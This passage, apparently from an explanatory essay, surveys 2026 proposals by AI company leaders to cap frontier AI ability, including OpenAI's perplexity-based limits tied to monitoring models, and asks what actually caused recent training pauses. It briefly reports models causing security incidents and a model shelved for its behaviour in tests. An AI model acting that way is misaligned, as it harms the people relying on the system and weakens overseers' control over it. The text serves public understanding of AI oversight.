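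Amodei would also let regulators block the training or use of models that pass certain levels of ability without corresponding improvements in safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he prefers this to caps on computing power and would let a government agency set the levels. Such a rule would avoid the problem that better algorithms cause for Aguirre's caps. But regulators can count chips before training starts, while they would have to predict a model's ability or measure it afterwards, which becomes harder above the human level.

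A few hours after Amodei's announcement, OpenAI proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people" in *People must remain in control of the future*, by its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman. The limits would rise as safeguards improved and as people became more capable. Before passing each limit, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate, and the first test would be whether they could reliably monitor what a model was doing, as Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) explains.

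To place the limits, OpenAI suggests using perplexity together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text and follows directly from the loss in pretraining:

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the actual next word a probability of 0.5 would have a perplexity of 2, and one that always gave it 0.25 would have a perplexity of 4, so lower perplexity means better prediction. Perplexity is a strange scale for a limit relative to people, because superhuman prediction doesn't imply superhuman writing, and reinforcement learning can make a model better at a task without making it better at prediction. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also concedes that companies calculate perplexity in different ways, according to UA.News. Altman calls the proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence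 Control Question* (2026).

Critics object from both sides. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, sees no need for the industry to slow down, but his company would get fewer orders if AI companies built fewer new models. Others suspect the AI companies of wanting rules that protect them from competitors. The journalist Reed Albergotti points out that a slowdown would also save the companies money, since each new model costs more than the last. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains instead that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence and that its best practices remain "woefully inadequate". The November releases give reason to take his description seriously.

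### What set off the pauses

None of these companies paused because a model had reached the human level. OpenAI's pauses in August and September followed security incidents, and it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved in tests. Anthropic set aside its riskier training environments after its own models had caused similar incidents, and it postponed pretraining because its safeguards fell short of the standard it wanted for the next model.

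The level of ability still mattered indirectly. A model that couldn't break into computers would not have caused these incidents, and a company has less reason to guard a weak model against theft. But the ability that mattered was skill at particular dangerous tasks, which has no fixed relation to the human level in general. The same models might have caused no pause if the safeguards had been better, and a weaker model with worse safeguards might have caused one earlier.

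Amodei comes closer to proposing a pause at the human level when he worries about AI that builds its successor, because people now do that job. But he wants to slow progress before AI can do the whole job without people, and he would let progress continue afterwards under supervision. Of the companies' measures, only OpenAI's proposed limit refers to human ability as such. It isn't in force, and it would let AI exceed the human level by a margin that nobody has yet specified.

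The pauses have also been too short to show up as a plateau. The Epoch index rises 16 points a year, so a complete halt of 11 days would reduce the gain by about half a point and one of six weeks by just under 2 points, and neither company halted everything. A law like the one Aguirre wants could produce a real plateau near the human level. It would be recognisable because general systems would stop improving on many tasks at once, soon after the law took effect, while specialised tools kept getting better.
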